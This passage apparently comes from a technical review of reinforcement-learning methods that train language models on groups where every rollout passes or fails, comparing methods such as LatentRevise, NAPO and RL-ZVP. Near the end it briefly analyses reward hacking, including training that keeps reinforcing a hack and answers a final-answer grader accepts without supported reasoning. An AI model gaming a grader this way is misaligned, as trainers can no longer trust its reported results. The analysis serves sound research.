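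Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9% over four math and science tests after this stage, compared with 55.8% for GRPO with correctness alone. Without the sub-question rewards, the average fell to 56.9%, so those rewards account for most of the gain. The MATH-500 scores in these averages aren't multiples of 0.2%, so they can't come from answering each of the 500 problems once. They match a subset of about 134 problems, which makes them noisier than scores on the full set.

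Giving the model a complete solution has worked less well. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) swapped correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model into the failed groups of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2024, this did no better than continuing to train without those solutions. The researchers suggest that the problems were beyond the smaller model's capacity.

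### Reading the failed attempts

Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, turn a failed rollout into a successful one by editing the model's internal representation of it. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The method adjusts those numbers and leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Take a failed rollout and split it into its first 80% and the rest.
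2. Adjust the embeddings of the first part in ten small steps. Each step makes the known correct answer more likely and the original failed ending less likely, while trying to keep the text fluent. The result must remain a blend of real token embeddings.
3. Let the model write a new ending from the adjusted beginning, and keep it only if the final answer is correct.
4. Convert the adjusted embeddings back to the nearest tokens, and add the complete text to the group as a pass.

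About 40% of previously failed prompts yielded at least one success. Guo and colleagues then trained each model only on prompts it had failed in all 32 attempts. The table shows average accuracy over four math tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 18.2% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7% | 19.4% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 21.0% |
| GRPO with LatentRevise, groups of 8 | 18.1% | 22.6% |

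For the smaller model, increasing the group size from 8 to 16 gave most of the improvement that LatentRevise did, but took 9.6 hours compared with 7.2 for LatentRevise.

The method depends mainly on the answer key, although it is described as learning from failures. Without the pull toward the correct answer, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 11.0%, below its level before training, whereas it still reached 17.3% without the push away from the failed ending.

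The recovered text may also teach poor reasoning. With the paper's step sizes, each embedding is still about 66% its original token after ten steps, so converting back to tokens probably restores much of the failed text. That fits the paper's observation that many new endings contain phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider". But the model wrote those endings from embeddings that the steps had shifted toward the answer, and the text used for training doesn't contain that shift. The ending can therefore give a correct answer that the visible reasoning doesn't support, and the grader would accept it because it checks only the final answer.

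Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs that a failed prompt was close to its first success. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 prompts for ten steps and compared failed rollouts on prompts the model soon solved with failed rollouts on prompts it didn't. Those on the soon-solved prompts had higher entropy near the beginning, meaning the model was less certain which token to write next. The difference mostly disappeared later in the text.

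The training method NAPO divides the model's uncertainty in the first fifth of each failed rollout by its uncertainty over the whole rollout. When every rollout in a group fails, NAPO rescales these ratios from 0 to 1 and uses them as penalties. The rollout with the highest ratio gets an advantage of −1, and the one with the lowest gets 0.

This gives the largest penalties to the failures that look most like those on prompts the model soon solved. Zhu and colleagues reason that a penalty can redirect the model toward an alternative when it is uncertain, while a confident failure is harder to change. The idea is plausible, but their evidence doesn't establish it. They labeled every rollout by its prompt, so the comparison shows which prompts are promising, not which of eight failures on the same prompt is better. The rescaling also has the familiar problem of magnifying small differences.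 If the ratios in a group differ by only 0.01, one rollout still gets −1 and another 0.

| Test | GRPO, one attempt | NAPO, one attempt | GRPO, 256 attempts | NAPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.3% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 73.5% | 71.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

With many attempts per problem, the model trained with NAPO solved three more problems on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025, but its accuracy with one attempt didn't clearly improve. Giving every failure in an all-fail group the same small penalty of −0.1 hurt accuracy, and that run scored 20 points below NAPO on AIME 2024 with one attempt.

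### Replacing the reward inside a uniform group

The remaining methods train on uniform groups using only a signal other than correctness. An accidental side reward would have the same effect, so the safeguards in these methods matter most.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose RL-ZVP, which leaves mixed groups alone and gives every token in a uniform group its own advantage. If H is the entropy at that token,

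all-pass group: advantage = α × H

all-fail group: advantage = −α × (highest H in the rollout − H)

Suppose α is 0.1 and a rollout has three tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. If every rollout in the group passes, the tokens' advantages are +0.01, +0.05 and +0.20. If every rollout fails, they are −0.19, −0.15 and 0. The method therefore rewards uncertain tokens, which often mark a choice between lines of reasoning, the most when the group passes and penalizes them the least when it fails.

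The main safeguard is that tokens in a correct rollout never get a negative advantage and tokens in a wrong one never get a positive advantage. The method also doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so α controls the size of the update.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, 3 to 5 times the rollouts | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 55.1% |

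These are averages over six math tests. The gain depends on tuning α carefully. On the three tests used to tune the smaller model, accuracy was 49.9% at α = 0.1, 46.8% at 0.05 and 45.8% at 0.3, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. Replacing the entropy formula with a plain +1 or −1 also removed nearly all the gain, but it made most of the advantages much larger. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using entropy from the benefit of a smaller update.

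RL-ZVP penalizes uncertain tokens least, while NAPO penalizes rollouts with an uncertain beginning most. Both could be right, because RL-ZVP compares tokens within a rollout and NAPO compares rollouts within a group. Still, the reported gains from two methods with opposite intuitions are a reason to doubt that either explanation is settled.

Le and colleagues tested only pass-or-fail correctness rewards, so their results don't cover runs that also have a side reward. The code applies the formula when all the rewards in a group are equal. As with dynamic sampling, this check needs to use only the main reward.

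Mu and colleagues use length to get a signal from easy prompts. Their relative length reward applies only when the pass rate in a group is above a threshold, and only to correct rollouts. It compares each one's length with the group average, divides by a constant and caps the result. (As printed, the formula favors longer answers unless the constant is negative, so anyone copying it should check the sign.)

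They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and capped training answers at about 4,000 tokens. The cap alone shortened test answers by 8%, while the cap and the length reward together shortened them by 20%. Average accuracy over four tests was 62.8% before training, 62.6% with the cap alone and 60.8% with the reward added. Accuracy fell most on MATH-500, the easiest test, from 87.3% to 83.6%, and fell only 0.4 points on AIME 2024. Peng and colleagues' length-penalty baseline also lost the most accuracy on its easiest test.

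As a final safeguard, they chose the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those whose accuracy on 200 validation problems had fallen by no more than 1 point. Accuracy on the tests fell by 2 points. The cap on the length reward gives less protection than it seems to, because normalizing by the standard deviation rescales the reward in a group where every answer passes.

The second stage of *SCOPE-RL* replaces the reward for a correct answer with a quality score. A wrong answer still gets 0. For a correct one, a fixed language-model judge labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The score is the share of useful steps, with penalties for each of the other four labels and a milder penalty for the number of steps.

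After the first stage, this raised average accuracy only from 65.9% to 66.4%, but shortened answers from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. The share of useful steps, as labeled by separate judge models, rose from 60.7% to 64.5%. On 200 problems that both models solved, three experts preferred the *SCOPE-RL* answer to the GRPO answer 70.5% of the time. This human comparison is more convincing, because labels from models can reward text that merely appeals to models. The second stage also reduced variety somewhat. On one set of 15 AIME problems, the number solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 14 after the first stage to 12 after the second.

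### Which signals favor progress

| Method | What separates the rollouts | Link to solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| EFRame | The grader, after more attempts | Direct, if the grader is right |
| MagicBeanStalk | The grader, on new problems | Direct on the new problems, indirect on the original ones |
| SCOPE-RL, first stage | Graded answers to sub-questions | Close, if the solution needs those steps |
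| LatentRevise | The grader, after the answer key steers the text | Final answer only |
| NAPO | Uncertainty near the beginning | Observed between prompts, not within a group |
| RL-ZVP | Uncertainty at each token | None shown between failures |
| Relative length reward | Length | None, but applies only to correct answers |
| SCOPE-RL, second stage | A judge's view of each step | Depends on the judge, but applies only to correct answers |

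When every response in a group passes, a signal unrelated to correctness can still train the model toward something the trainer wants, such as clarity. But when they all fail, the signal can only make some failures more common than others, as Wang's dense prediction reward did.

Methods that restore variation in the main reward give a useful signal only to the extent that the grader is accurate. A wrong answer key is a particular danger on prompts that the model never solves. More sampling will sometimes produce the key's wrong answer by chance, but LatentRevise searches for text that leads to it. Generated problems add new errors. When Lu and colleagues had three strong models check 150 of their math problems, all three rejected the reference answer for 8% of them. Keeping only problems that the model passes 1 to 7 times in 8 won't remove such a problem if the model sometimes makes the same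 mistake as the teacher.

Once every rollout in a group uses a reward hack, ordinary GRPO stops reinforcing the hack, but RL-ZVP treats the group as a success and keeps reinforcing it. If the answer key is wrong and every rollout is marked as a failure, RL-ZVP penalizes the correct solutions.

### Waste or information

There is good evidence that uniform groups make poor training data for ordinary GRPO, which supports discarding them. In Lu and colleagues' collection of about 78,000 math problems, gpt-oss-120b either passed all 8 attempts or failed all 8 on 88% of the problems. Training on the whole collection raised its average by 1.1 points, while training on only the solvable mixed problems raised it by 5.8. *EFRame* did poorly when it kept second-round failures, and Wang's agents succeeded when the trainer dropped all-fail groups, which suggests that such failures can harm training.

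Le and colleagues reply that generating rollouts takes about half of each training step, so throwing them away wastes a lot of time. Their strongest result is their method's 5.5-point lead over dynamic sampling on the 8-billion-parameter model, even though dynamic sampling used several times as many rollouts. But dynamic sampling did no better than ordinary GRPO in that experiment, so it may have been a weak baseline. On the smaller model, the lead was only 1 point.

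Mu and colleagues provide separate evidence that a model can learn from wrong answers. They computed advantages as usual, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only the failures. Its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 28.8% to 35.0%, compared with 36.4% when it trained on both passes and failures. However, those failures came from mixed groups, where the model could already produce a correct answer and probability could shift toward it. In an all-fail group, lowering the probability of eight wrong answers may only make other wrong answers more likely.

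Much of the disagreement comes from treating a group of rollouts and its prompt as the same thing. Eight identical failures contain no information about which one was best, but the prompt may still have a known answer, a worked solution or gradable steps. SCOPE-RL's first stage, LatentRevise and MagicBeanStalk all use such information. Their results show that hard prompts are worth keeping, but not that the failed rollouts themselves contain much to learn from.

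The claim that rollouts in an all-fail group are informative by themselves rests mainly on the entropy methods. A simple, direct test would compare three training runs with the same prompts and number of rollouts: one that discards all-fail groups, one that applies the entropy-based advantages, and one that randomly shuffles those advantages within each group before applying them. If the shuffled run did as well as the unshuffled one, the benefit would come from the size or sign of the penalties, not from entropy identifying better failures.
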